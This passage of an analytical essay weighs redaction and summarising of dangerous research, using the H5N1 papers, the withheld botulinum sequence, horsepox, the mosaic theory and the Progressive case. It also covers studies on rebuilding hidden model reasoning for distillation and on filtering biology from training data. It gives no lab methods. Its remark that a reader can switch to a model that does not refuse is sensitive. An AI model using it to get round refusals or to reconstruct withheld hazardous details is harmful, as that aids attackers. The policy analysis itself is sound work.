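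When the board met in March, officials told its members that redaction would trigger export controls and that they had found no workable way to share the full text with selected readers. American export rules generally exempt research that scientists publish openly. A passage cut from a paper loses that exemption, so sending it to a colleague abroad may require a licence. This left the board to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Its members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

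The board also had a scientific reason for changing its mind. The authors had briefed its members and clarified their manuscripts, and Fouchier had explained that ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it. The consensus was that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, put more weight on the practical problem and said that "they couldn't make redaction work". Neither reason concerned how well attackers could work out the redacted details, so the reversal is poor evidence that redaction would have failed against them.

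The redacted papers had been due in March. In practice, the dispute mainly delayed publication by two or three months and brought both papers far more publicity than they would otherwise have received, which added to the attention hazard.

### The missing botulinum sequence

Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, is the most poisonous substance known. For decades scientists had recognised seven types, and the US government stockpiled antitoxins against all of them. In October 2013 a team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*. The bacteria that produced it came from a baby with botulism. In tests on mice, none of the seven antitoxins neutralised the new toxin, and a new antitoxin that the team raised in rabbits was fairly weak.

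Arnon's team asked the journal to leave out the toxin's gene sequence so that nobody could make the toxin before doctors had a good treatment. The journal normally requires authors to deposit such sequences in a public database, but it made an exception. The journal's deputy editor, David Hooper, said the sequence "wouldn't be withheld forever", according to *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, an article from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service. The plan was to release the sequence once an antitoxin existed, and Hooper saw no drawback to the secrecy apart from that wait.

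The microbiologist David Relman, who wrote an editorial to accompany the papers, thought the approach had merit. But he warned that secrecy could only delay the data getting out, and that withholding data casually or often would endanger research in general.

Casadevall and colleagues praised the journal that December for "responsible scientific journalism". They knew of no earlier life-science paper redacted for security reasons, and they thought the journal had shown that the approach the NSABB had wanted for H5N1 was feasible. Their approval was not quite independent, because all six of them, including Relman, had served on the NSABB.

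Their editorial also gives the usual objections to redaction, which are that other scientists cannot reproduce the study, that readers cannot see the evidence for its conclusions, and that the data may later prove useful in ways nobody can foresee. Casadevall and colleagues then ask several questions the journal had left open, which were how responsible scientists would get the sequence to confirm the work and develop antidotes, who counted as responsible, who would preserve the data, and whether the secrecy would ever expire. They were also unsure whether the papers complied with the export rules that had blocked the H5N1 cuts.

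The first of these questions turned out to be the most important. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked Arnon for the bacterial strain in 2011, and officials from several agencies asked again at a meeting in May 2012. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) reported from internal emails that an NIH official warned him that September that the country might have "a potentially serious vulnerability" and threatened to give up on the matter. The CDC received the strain in January 2014.

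The California department had told reporters that it withheld the sequence at the request of federal agencies. The emails contradicted this account, and the department admitted to NPR that it was untrue. The federal government had supported publication and had not recommended keeping the sequence secret.

Outside specialists had no more success than the officials in getting the sequence. Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher in Hannover, asked repeatedly for all or even part of it, which he said would have improved diagnostic tests worldwide. Without it, laboratories could not identify a patient poisoned by the new toxin. He said Arnon told him to search the web for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel doubted on technical grounds that the sequence posed any threat. He also suspected that the toxin was just a hybrid of known types, but he couldn't check.

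Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years, complained to the journal that nobody could properly evaluate the discovery without access to the materials. He told NPR that with the gene, his laboratory could have made the toxin and studied it definitively. But Arnon feared that an attacker would also make the toxin, and the data that would let an expert check the claim could also be used by an expert to do harm.

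Within a year of getting the strain, other laboratories found that the toxin was a hybrid, as Rummel had suspected, and that the antitoxin already in the national stockpile worked against it. In Connecticut Public's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014), the CDC's Robert Tauxe compares the toxin to the scissors on a Swiss Army knife. Its blades resemble those of one known type, while its handle, which the immune system recognises, closely resembles that of another, for which doctors already had an antitoxin.

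Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC's botulism laboratory, told CIDRAP that the California team had used an older military antitoxin, which may have been less potent than the one in her tests. She called this a guess. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration released the sequence in December 2014, partly because they knew of the CDC's early results. Maslanka's team published its results in June 2015.

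The original error came from the mouse tests, but the secrecy made it harder to find. Anyone who knew the field and saw the sequence would have noticed that the handle looked familiar and had good reason to try the matching antitoxin. Arnon's team justified the redaction by saying that no treatment existed, but the redaction hid some of the best evidence against that claim. Withholding the strain probably did more damage, because the CDC needed it for direct tests. A journal can redact a sequence and still require the authors to send samples to qualified laboratories. The editors later said they had expected the authors to share both the sequence and the strain.

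One of the journal's reviewers agreed that releasing the sequence at once was too risky, but advised the authors to wait a year or two and then publish everything rather than omit it. The reviewer wrote that without the sequence, the paper had "little value for medicine, public health or biodefense". A wait of about 14 months would have been enough. It would also have avoided a public warning that the poison was untreatable, when it was treatable. It would not have helped get the strain out of California.

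Paul Keim, a former NSABB chair who had signed the 2013 editorial, was more critical in a commentary on the CDC results. He still thought the journal had been right to publish the warning and cut the sequence. But he thought other laboratories should have had the strain sooner, perhaps before publication, and could have received the sequence in confidence. Because they didn't receive it, someone had to determine the sequence again. Keim suggested leaving such data with a neutral third party or setting a date for their release, so that scientists couldn't use security as an excuse to hold back competitors.

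Even after a successful redaction, someone has to keep the withheld information secret. Arnon worried that hackers would look for the sequence, or that anyone could request it under California's public records law. His team deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off its hard drives. He also encouraged the journal's editors to write in support of withholding the sequence, in case someone challenged the decision in court.

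### Horsepox, published with its methods

In January 2018, by contrast, the journal *PLOS ONE* left the methods in when it published a paper by Ryan Noyce, David Evans and a colleague, who had built horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not threaten people, and scientists think it may be extinct in nature. But it is related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before vaccination wiped it out. Critics feared that the same approach would help someone recreate smallpox.

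The horsepox researchers presented their work as a step towards a safer smallpox vaccine and argued that they had combined techniques other scientists had already published. The journal's committee on dual-use research concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists horsepox, H5N1 and the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic flu virus among disputed cases that all ended in publication.

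Withholding the genetic sequence, as was done in the botulinum papers, would have achieved little because the horsepox genome was already public. The result was public too, since Evans had told a World Health Organization committee about it in 2016 and newspapers had reported it in 2017. Redaction could have removed only the practical account of how the team assembled the virus. Any benefit to attackers from that account would have gone mostly to laboratories in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", which were competent but new to this family of viruses.

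Despite that risk, publishing the horsepox methods let readers examine the claim. Specialists argued about whether the paper should have appeared, but they could see how much of the method was new. The botulinum specialists had spent months unable to tell whether there was a new toxin at all. However, the horsepox methods cannot be made secret again, whereas Arnon's team could have released the sequence at any time.

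### What attackers would have gained

These cases do not show what an attacker would have done with the full text. There is no public evidence that anyone has tried to use the H5N1, botulinum or horsepox papers to do harm. But very few people attempt biological attacks, so there would probably be no known attempts even if the papers had made an attack somewhat more likely to succeed. The lack of attempts is therefore weak evidence that full publication was safe, and equally weak evidence that the botulinum redaction prevented anything.

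The cases give some idea of how hard the missing parts were to replace. Fouchier and Kawaoka reached similar results at about the same time, and Casadevall and colleagues cite two more papers on laboratory mutations in bird flu that appeared in 2013. These laboratories did not need each other's mutation lists, but they were among the best in the world and had government funding, so their success is weak evidence of what a less capable group could do. The list might have saved such a group a great deal of work, and redaction might have delayed the group for years.

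The botulinum sequence was harder to replace. It came from a strain found in one patient, and nobody could have worked it out from published research. Rummel guessed what sort of toxin it was, but six months after publication he still did not have the sequence, despite his expertise and repeated requests. An attacker without the strain would have been no better placed unless they stole the data. The comparison suggests, as a rule of thumb, that redaction should be more effective when the missing part is a fact about a rare sample than when it is the result of an experiment that others can run.

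Yet the botulinum redaction probably protected very little. An existing antitoxin worked, and the toxin combined parts of two toxins that scientists had already described. In the uplift formula, the share removed, R, may have been close to 100%, but the uplift from the full text, U, was small. Arnon's team could not have known this in 2013 without letting others check its tests. Such mistakes are likely to be common, because people want to redact new findings, which few laboratories have had a chance to confirm.

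### American policy in late 2026

*H5N1*, a retrospective by the retired judge and former NSABB member Ehrlich (2014), found that there was still no consensus on how to oversee dual-use research. Arturo Casadevall told NPR that year that journals were making such decisions as they went along and lacked the expertise to do it well. He and other editors wanted a national board to assess risky papers. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that a 1985 presidential directive treats the results of basic research as either open or classified, with nothing in between. Classifying work already done in an open laboratory is impractical. Editors therefore tended to publish in full, often after asking authors for more detail on safety precautions.

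On 20 July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced a 2024 policy on dual-use research and several older ones. It mainly controls which experiments receive federal money. Agencies may not fund work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven listed ways and could seriously harm society. The list includes making an agent more transmissible and recreating an extinct one, so the ban would probably cover experiments like Fouchier's and might cover the horsepox work. Purely computational research, including the use of AI to design proteins, mostly falls outside the ban.

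The policy is much less strict about publication. Journals "should consider" setting up reviews for papers on potentially dangerous research, and editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review. Authors whose journal advises them to identify such work in their cover letters must describe their precautions and any limits on information that came with their funding. Universities must also avoid releasing information that compromises national security. But the policy has no procedure for redacting a paper or for getting the removed part to scientists who need it. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, says in its 2026 summary that the policy is not meant to impede researchers' ability to publish.

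Those funding conditions may be the most important part. In 2011 the NSABB saw the H5N1 manuscripts only after the experiments were over and Fouchier had spoken in Malta. Under the new policy, a research team whose proposal might fall within the banned categories must submit a plan for reducing the risks before it receives money. The plan can include telling journals about the work before submitting a paper, and other controls on sharing information. Agencies could use the plan to settle what a paper will leave out before the research produces anything that could leak.

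It is not yet clear how they will use it. The policy gave agencies until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance to universities, and universities until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review bodies. A 2025 executive order suspends federal funding for potentially dangerous work until the new system is running. There is also no agreed standard for what to cut. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends that publishers, funders and security agencies draw up criteria for redacting or delaying methods. Casadevall and colleagues called for much the same discussion in 2013.

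## Summaries and plain-language versions

Researchers can release a simpler account of their findings instead of cutting passages from the technical paper. Simplifying can mean removing content, which limits what any reader can learn from the text, or making the same content easier to read, which mostly helps people who would have struggled with the original. According to *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, researchers writing for lay readers have sometimes done both, translating the technical language and leaving out difficult information.

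| Version | Likely effect on novices | Likely effect on experts |
|---|---|---|
| Full content, technical language | They miss much of it without help | They gain all that the paper offers |
| Full content, plain language | They gain more than from the original | They gain about the same, perhaps faster |
| Some content removed, technical language | They gain very little | They get the idea and may work out some of the rest |
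| Some content removed, plain language | They learn what is possible but not how to do it | They get the idea and may work out some of the rest |

How much novices gain from a plain rewrite that keeps the full content depends on how far difficult language was holding them back.

### Trials of plain language

Most of the evidence comes from medicine. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, publishes a plain-language summary of each review alongside a technical abstract. In *A summary to communicate evidence from systematic reviews to the public*, Santesso, Rader and colleagues tested a new format for these summaries against the existing one, with 143 members of the public in five countries. They found that 53% of those given the new format understood the treatment's benefits and harms and the quality of the evidence, compared with 18% of those given the existing one. The improvement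 did not depend on education. Both groups read summaries, so the trial does not show how a summary compares with a full paper.

Readers with some training seem to benefit less from plain-language summaries. In *Do Cochrane summaries help student midwives understand the findings*, Alderdice, McNeill and colleagues (2016) gave 813 midwifery students either the abstract or the plain-language summary of two reviews and asked them to pick the statement that best described each result. When the result was clear, 64.2% of those who read the plain-language summary chose correctly, compared with 59.6% of those who read the abstract. When it was uncertain, the figures were 39.3% and 42.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

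The same trial gave half the students versions without the authors' conclusions. Removing the conclusions made little difference for the clear result, but for the uncertain one it lowered the share of correct answers from 44.7% to 37.3%. Plain language did not make up for the missing conclusions, since the students who had the plain version without them did worst, at 32.5%.

The closest test of a plain rewrite that keeps the full content is a Google study, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025). The team used an AI model to rewrite 31 passages in simpler language while losing as little information as possible. They recruited 4,563 adults who had not studied the subject of the passages and randomly assigned them to read the originals, the rewrites or both. Readers of the originals answered 44.3% of the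 questions correctly, compared with 48.2% for readers of the rewrites. For biomedical papers, the gain was 14.6 percentage points. Readers of the rewrites were also more confident in their answers, even in biology and in literature and philosophy, where the team does not report better scores.

Dangerous life-science papers are written much like those biomedical passages, so plain rewrites would probably help novices understand them. But none of these trials asked participants to use what they had read. A novice who understands every sentence of a laboratory method may still be unable to carry it out, as most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial were, even with AI help. The participants also had little reason to persist with a hard text, whereas someone planning an attack could spend weeks on it with a textbook. A plain version might save that person time without changing the outcome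 much. In the invented example used earlier to explain uplift, a plain rewrite doubled a novice's chance of success, which is probably too high for laboratory work, though no trial has tested it.

### How much a summary withholds from a capable reader

Nobody is likely to test how much experts can do with summaries of dangerous papers, but AI companies have created a rough substitute for that test. The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini hide their models' raw reasoning and show users only a summary, as OpenAI did with o1. A rival with the full reasoning could train its own model on it, a form of copying called distillation. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, describe the summaries as a defence against distillation that still gives users some insight into how the model reached its answer. However, Zhang, Morris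 and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, say it is not known whether the companies designed the summaries to prevent copying.

Researchers can measure the effect by training a smaller "student" model on different versions of the same material. Zhang and colleagues did this with DeepSeek's R1, whose full reasoning is public. The table gives one student's scores on a test of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems. The last column gives R, the share of uplift removed, calculated from those scores.

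| What the student learned from | Score | Share of uplift removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no extra training) | 28.3% | n/a |
| R1's full reasoning | 43.7% | 0% |
| Summaries and answers as they stood | 24.0% | over 100% |
| Reasoning that another model rebuilt from summaries and answers | 36.3% | 48% |
| Reasoning that another model rebuilt from answers alone | 29.7% | 91% |

Training the student model directly on the summaries made it worse than no training. When a model weaker than R1 first expanded the summaries into full-length reasoning, training on the result gave about half the benefit of training on R1's original reasoning, though this figure is rough. The rebuilt reasoning only had to teach the student something useful, not match R1's. Reasoning rebuilt from the answers alone was of little use, so the summaries contained a good deal of useful information that the answers did not.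 With a different student model, reasoning rebuilt from the summaries worked slightly better than the original, so in that case summarizing removed none of the uplift.

Even that may overstate the protection, because a serious copier would keep training the model after the copying stage. Javaheri and colleagues did this with their student models, using trial and reward. A student that had learned from rebuilt reasoning was behind one that had learned from the full text before this training, but there was essentially no gap afterwards. They got a similar result when copying from two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. Their students were small, and they tested only mathematics. They note that summaries still have some value, since summarising reportedly keeps models from revealing memorised passwords and makes copiers do extra work.

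Very short summaries can still teach a lot. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained student models to carry out long tasks in everyday computer applications by learning from a stronger model's actions. One student completed 7.3% of the tasks before training and 17.9% after learning from the actions alone. Adding summaries of the reasoning, about a fifth of its length, raised this to 34.5%, compared with 29.2% for a student that learned from the full reasoning. Students trained with summaries did better in all four such comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. When the same summaries were used in a different way, the student reached only 23.4%, so how much a summary teaches depends partly on how it is used.

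The same student completed 35.1% of the tasks after learning only from the actions of GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model, and 48.2% after also learning from the summaries of its reasoning that OpenAI supplies. The model's full reasoning is hidden, so these results don't show how much more the student would have learned from it.

Removing all the reasoning can protect much more. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that one small model scored 57.7% on a mathematics test after training on full reasoning, but 5.2% after training on final answers alone. The students that learned from actions did much better than the model trained on answers, likely because a list of actions contains most of the method, while the answer to a mathematics problem contains almost none. A summary of a dangerous finding could resemble either, depending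 on whether it names the steps.

These results may not fully apply to people, who learn from text differently than models do. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a model trained to use websites succeeded 41.5% of the time after learning from full reasoning, 33.6% after learning without any reasoning, and only 26.8% after learning from reasoning cut off at 250 characters. The shortened examples may have taught the model to break off its own reasoning partway through, whereas a human reader would notice that text was missing.

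Rewriting a model's reasoning can also keep it useful to people while making it less useful for training other models. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, showed different versions of R1's reasoning to separate groups of 25 people. On a five-point scale, readers of the full text rated the effort of reading at 4.5 and readers of the summaries at 2.4. Yet three of the four models the researchers trained learned best from the full text. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, rewrote reasoning so that people mostly found it as informative as the original. A large student model trained on the rewritten version scored 46.9% on competition mathematics, compared with 54.2% when trained on the original.

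The exact percentages therefore don't apply to human attackers. But a capable person who knows the result, and roughly how someone reached it, can probably often find their own way there. This is easiest when attempts are quick to check. A computer can mark a mathematics answer in moments, and the further training by trial and reward relied on that. A failed laboratory experiment can take weeks and may not show what went wrong. Summarizing a laboratory method therefore probably withholds more from an attacker than summarizing a mathematical solution.

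### Warnings that attract attention

A summary with no usable detail can still do harm if it persuades someone to start looking. The best-known evidence is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, sent to its military commander, Muhammad Atef, on 15 April 1999. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point (2010) published part of it. Zawahiri, who had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons, wrote that despite their extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew ...", by repeatedly voicing concern that they could be made simply from easily available materials. The two men started a weapons programme the following month, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

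He almost certainly knew already that such weapons existed, since in the same message he dates Western interest in them to before the First World War. The claim that they were easy to make seems to have caught his attention. Plain-language warnings often include this kind of information about feasibility because it makes the danger sound urgent.

However, one message is limited evidence. Zawahiri may have cited the enemy's fears because they would help him persuade Atef. Al-Qaeda also had other motives. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* suggests that it may have set up its biological programme, around 1999, out of frustration with a stalled nuclear effort, or because it wanted biological weapons for their particular uses. We also know of the message only because journalists obtained an al-Qaeda computer in Kabul, and groups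 that heard the same warnings and ignored them would have left no such record. The message is good evidence that public warnings can influence a group that already wants to kill many people, but it doesn't show how often this happens or whether al-Qaeda would have started the programme anyway.

Attention matters most when the publication also teaches attackers something useful, as the invented example from earlier helps to show. With nothing published, its ten expert groups and thousand novices would have 0.6 expected successes in total. Suppose a summary teaches them nothing useful, but its publicity brings in nine thousand more novices. Expected successes rise to 1.5. If the full text appeared with the same publicity, they would rise to 52.5, because the newcomers would also be more likely to succeed.

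Attention is therefore most dangerous when usable details are easy to find. The NSABB's proposed cuts to the H5N1 papers would not have removed the attention hazard, but they would have left fewer details for newcomers to find. If Zawahiri's account is accurate, people who write public warnings should also be wary of saying that an attack would be easy. They can usually explain the danger and the precautions without saying so.

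### When a model can explain any text

Language models have weakened the accidental protection that difficult language gave technical papers against some novices. Someone who has the full text can ask a model to restate a paragraph, define a term or answer a follow-up question, which is more help than a fixed lay version gives. Google's trial used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which far more capable models have since replaced. Human writers don't set a very high standard for models to match. Cochrane's plain-language summaries are generally difficult to read despite its guidelines for authors, according to *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025).

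Publishing a dangerous method only in technical language offers little protection, because readers can have a public AI model explain it. Some models refuse to explain material that looks dangerous, but a reader needs only one that will. For the same reason, a faithful plain-language version of a paper that is already public in full adds less risk than it once did, although it can still add risk by drawing attention to the paper.

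Removing content still protects information that a model cannot supply from elsewhere. For example, rewording the botulinum papers could not have restored the missing gene sequence. Removing steps that any specialist could fill in offers less protection, since a model with specialist knowledge may fill them in too. The model may also produce a fluent but wrong guess, and a novice would have trouble recognizing the error. An expert could check the guess against other published work, and would often need only a few missing pieces.

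## Combining scattered public information

A reader of a redacted paper can also consult other public sources, such as papers, theses, patents, conference talks and news reports, and each may contain part of what the editors cut. The mosaic argument is the claim that pieces of information that are harmless separately can reveal something harmful when combined. Governments use it to justify withholding facts that look harmless. By the same reasoning, redaction protects information only if readers cannot derive it from everything else that is public.

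A redaction delays a reader by at most the time and effort that reader needs to derive the missing item from everything public, including the rest of the redacted paper. Deriving the botulinum sequence was effectively impossible for anyone without the strain, while specialists can fill in a step they all know with almost no effort. Public information also keeps growing, so the effort needed can fall after publication but almost never rises. A later paper may supply the missing item, and so may the organisation that withheld it, as when a software maker's fix reveals the flaw that its warning left vague.

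### Classifying a collection of harmless facts

Section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) lets American officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that would itself qualify for classification and that the separate items do not already reveal. The previous order had the same wording. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Navy told its classifiers to consider this rule because it was storing and transmitting so much data.

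The rule covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it does not apply to a private researcher who compiles newspaper articles. Officials must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do.

Specialists in classification have long disagreed about whether such rules make sense. In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, written under an earlier order, Quist (1992) argued that classifying a mere collection is usually pointless because an adversary can collect the same items. Quist relied on the Energy Department's "keystone principle" that if the whole is secret, at least one of its parts must be secret too. By that principle, officials who find that harmless items add up to a secret have made a mistake about at least one of them. In Quist's hypothetical case, the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations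 of all 500 are secret, which leaves no clear way to decide whether a list of 23 or 499 should be classified.

One weak supporting argument from Quist is that items that do no damage separately can do none together, because zeros add up to zero. This assumes that the total damage is the sum of the damage from each item, which proponents of the mosaic argument deny. The keystone principle doesn't depend on this assumption, and it is useful to anyone redacting a paper because it directs them to the piece that the others cannot replace. Quist's test for finding that piece is to assume that every reader is highly qualified in the field and knows everything already released on the subject.

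Quist makes an exception for compilers who add something of their own, such as expert judgement about which items to trust. A handbook or critical review with such additions can be more sensitive than its sources.

Most court disputes over the mosaic argument arise under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records. An agency may refuse to release a dull-looking record because a foreign analyst might combine it with others. In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), David Pozen accepted the theory as "essentially valid" but thought agencies were applying it in ways that were "unfalsifiable" and open to abuse, and had pressed it more aggressively after the attacks of September 2001. He wanted judges to examine such claims more closely. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, similarly distinguished the theory as a fact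 about the world, which nobody disputes, from its use as an argument in court.

The claims are hard to test because an agency that named the other pieces would help an adversary find them. It therefore names none, and the judge has to assess a prediction that some unknown analyst will combine this record with unknown others, when almost any record could be the last piece an analyst needs.

The government replies that judges are badly placed to decide. In a 1972 case that Quist quotes, an appeals court reasoned that information which seems trivial to the uninformed may matter greatly to someone with "a broad view of the scene". Courts have often deferred to officials for this reason. In 1982 a reporter wanted the readiness ratings of the Army's 168 major combat units. Under an Army regulation, a single unit's ratings were unclassified. The trial judge ordered the release of all the ratings,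 observing that different people could each ask for one unit's. An appeals court reversed the decision, relying largely on generals' sworn statements.

A judge cannot know what information a foreign analyst already has, but if judges defer to the agency for that reason, nobody outside the agency checks its claim that disclosure would be harmful. A journal or an AI company asks for the same trust when it withholds harmless-looking text because attackers could combine it with other information. It could at least follow the executive order and describe the harm it expects.

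### The Nth Country Experiment

One way to test a mosaic claim is to give capable people the public information and see what they can produce from it. In spring 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a "credible" weapon without using secret information. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, where the "Nth country" was whichever country might be next to build the bomb.

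According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, the physicists could read anything public and use the laboratory's computers for calculations, but they had to avoid all classified material. They had to communicate with their oversight committee in writing, because a facial expression might have told them whether they were on the right track. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory had expected the work to take one year, but it took three and ended in April 1967 with a hypothetical test.

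A State Department notice described the design as workable, and James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, told the team their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The design took about three person-years, a fifth of the effort in the Smyth Report's fifteen-scientist test, though Dobson and Selden could draw on two more decades of published physics.

The experiment had important limits. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They worked inside a weapons laboratory, with its library and computers, and their report listed possible security leaks there. They produced only a paper design, and making the nuclear material would have required several hundred staff and plants costing tens of millions of dollars. They were confident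 in their design, but they needed people with secret knowledge to confirm that it would have worked, and a real Nth country would have had nobody to ask.

The results therefore show that a small team working for a capable government could work out a withheld design in a few years, which is little effort compared with the rest of a weapons programme. They are much weaker evidence about what terrorists or amateurs could do.

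When the Energy Department released the project's reports decades later, it removed the bibliography, even though the sources it listed were unclassified. This fits Quist's exception for compilers who add expert judgement. The physicists had spent three years working out which public documents mattered, and thousands of such documents are of limited use to someone who doesn't know that.

### The Progressive case

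Twelve years after the experiment ended, Howard Morland, a journalist with a degree in economics, put together an account of the hydrogen bomb. He believed that secrecy was stifling public debate about nuclear weapons. Wellerstein recounts in *From classified to commonplace* that Morland spent two years reading public sources, interviewing former laboratory staff and trying out ideas on physicists who had no access to secrets. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, sent his article to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical details. The department answered that much of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

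In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the government made a very strong version of the mosaic argument. Judge Robert Warren recorded its claim that it could censor even public information if, once "drawn together, synthesized and collated", the information threatened immediate and irreparable harm. The legal basis was the Atomic Energy Act rather than the classification rules. The Act treats all data on nuclear weapon design as restricted, whoever produced them, until officials declassify them. The magazine's lawyers replied that any diligent person could find the same material.

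Warren sided with the government and in March 1979 barred the magazine from publishing the secret passages. He found that some of the information was scattered through public sources, but that no public account was as complete or accurate as the article. He also gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to recognise what was relevant and make the right guesses. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many specialists, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid some "blind alleys".

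Two physicists argued privately over whether such a country needed Morland's help, in letters that Morland (2002) published as *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence*. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the wartime bomb, had given the government a sworn statement. Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at Livermore, supported the magazine and sent Bethe several published articles that he thought already gave the secret away.

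Bethe and Kidder soon agreed on what each article contained when read separately, but disagreed about whether anyone would read them together. Bethe thought a foreign scientist would have to be very astute to connect them, and took comfort that "the most creative scientists do not usually read very much". He also pointed out that France had taken many years to get a hydrogen bomb, despite having excellent physicists and a strong desire for one. Kidder answered that any seriously interested government would have a competent team search the literature systematically, perhaps by computer. He put the chance that such a team would miss the articles, or fail to understand them, at nil.

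Kidder was too certain, but he made the stronger case in this exchange. Bethe had thought one magazine article vague, and it did not state the key idea itself, but it cited a journal paper that did, so a reader only had to follow the reference. In his last note, Bethe told Kidder "you are right" about that article and one other, though he still disagreed about France.

The lawsuit also drew attention to the article and helped confirm its contents. Foreign readers would otherwise have had to wonder whether Morland, an amateur, had got it right. Kidder complained that the government removed this doubt by filing unclassified statements that vouched for the article. The court also published its finding that Morland's account was more accurate than anything in print. Bethe accepted that the publicity gave other countries a reason to look into hydrogen bombs even if the article never appeared.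 But he asked what the government should do instead, since it could hardly let people publish any major secret just to avoid drawing attention to it. Kidder replied that the government should act only when it could show that the information was both important and still secret, and should otherwise allow publication without comment.

Officials also made several embarrassing mistakes, including accidentally releasing classified material. On 16 September 1979 a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter about the hydrogen bomb by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California. The Justice Department dropped the case the next day, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. The government called the case moot because similar information was now public. Wellerstein adds that the government was in danger of losing,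 and that dropping the case let it avoid a ruling on its power to restrict information that people work out for themselves. As a result, no higher court decided whether the mosaic argument could justify censoring a journalist.

*The Progressive* published the article that November. According to Wellerstein, no country without hydrogen bombs at the time developed them during the rest of the Cold War, except possibly Israel. This suggests that the article did little damage, though few countries could have used it, because building a hydrogen bomb first requires a working atomic bomb.

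### AI models that combine documents

Bethe relied on scientists not reading enough to connect scattered articles. That offers little protection now, because a language model's training can include millions of documents from every field, and a model with a search tool can collect many more.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can infer a fact that none of its training documents states. They gave models further training on the distances between well-known cities and a place identified only by a code. Afterwards a model could say that the place was Paris and answer other questions about it, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. In other tests, models that had seen only individual coin flips could tell whether the coin was biased, and models that had seen only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could define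 it.

The researchers were concerned that redacting dangerous facts from a model's training data may leave hints scattered through the rest. The models they tested were unreliable at combining such hints, especially when the models were smaller or the patterns were complicated. But GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5, and both are now far behind the best models, so these results probably understate what current models can infer.

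The tests were easier than reconstructing a redacted method in one respect, because the model already knew a great deal about Paris and only had to recognise it, whereas the missing part of a method may not be described in any public document. They were harder in another respect, because the model had to connect documents during training, without writing out its reasoning. An attacker can instead give a model the relevant papers, ask it about them, and let it reason at length. That is closer to what Kidder's imaginary team would have done, and it requires far fewer trained people.

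Model developers can try to prevent this by redacting the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text on dual-use biology, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models largely stayed ignorant through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. Safeguards added after the main training usually fail much sooner.

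That result is encouraging, because the scattered hints the filter left in were evidently not enough for these models to recover most of the missing knowledge. But the models were small even by 2025 standards, and a larger one might infer more from the same hints. Filtering also makes a model less able to help a biologist who works on defences against the same threats, and tests of unrelated abilities would not detect this.

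The protection weakened when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, because the filtered models could then use it. In the earlier formula, filtering removes x from the model but not from P. Filtering is most useful against a person who has the model but can't find the text or wouldn't know what to look for. But if all public copies of a method have passages missing, there may be no full text to supply, so redacting papers and filtering training data can reinforce each other.

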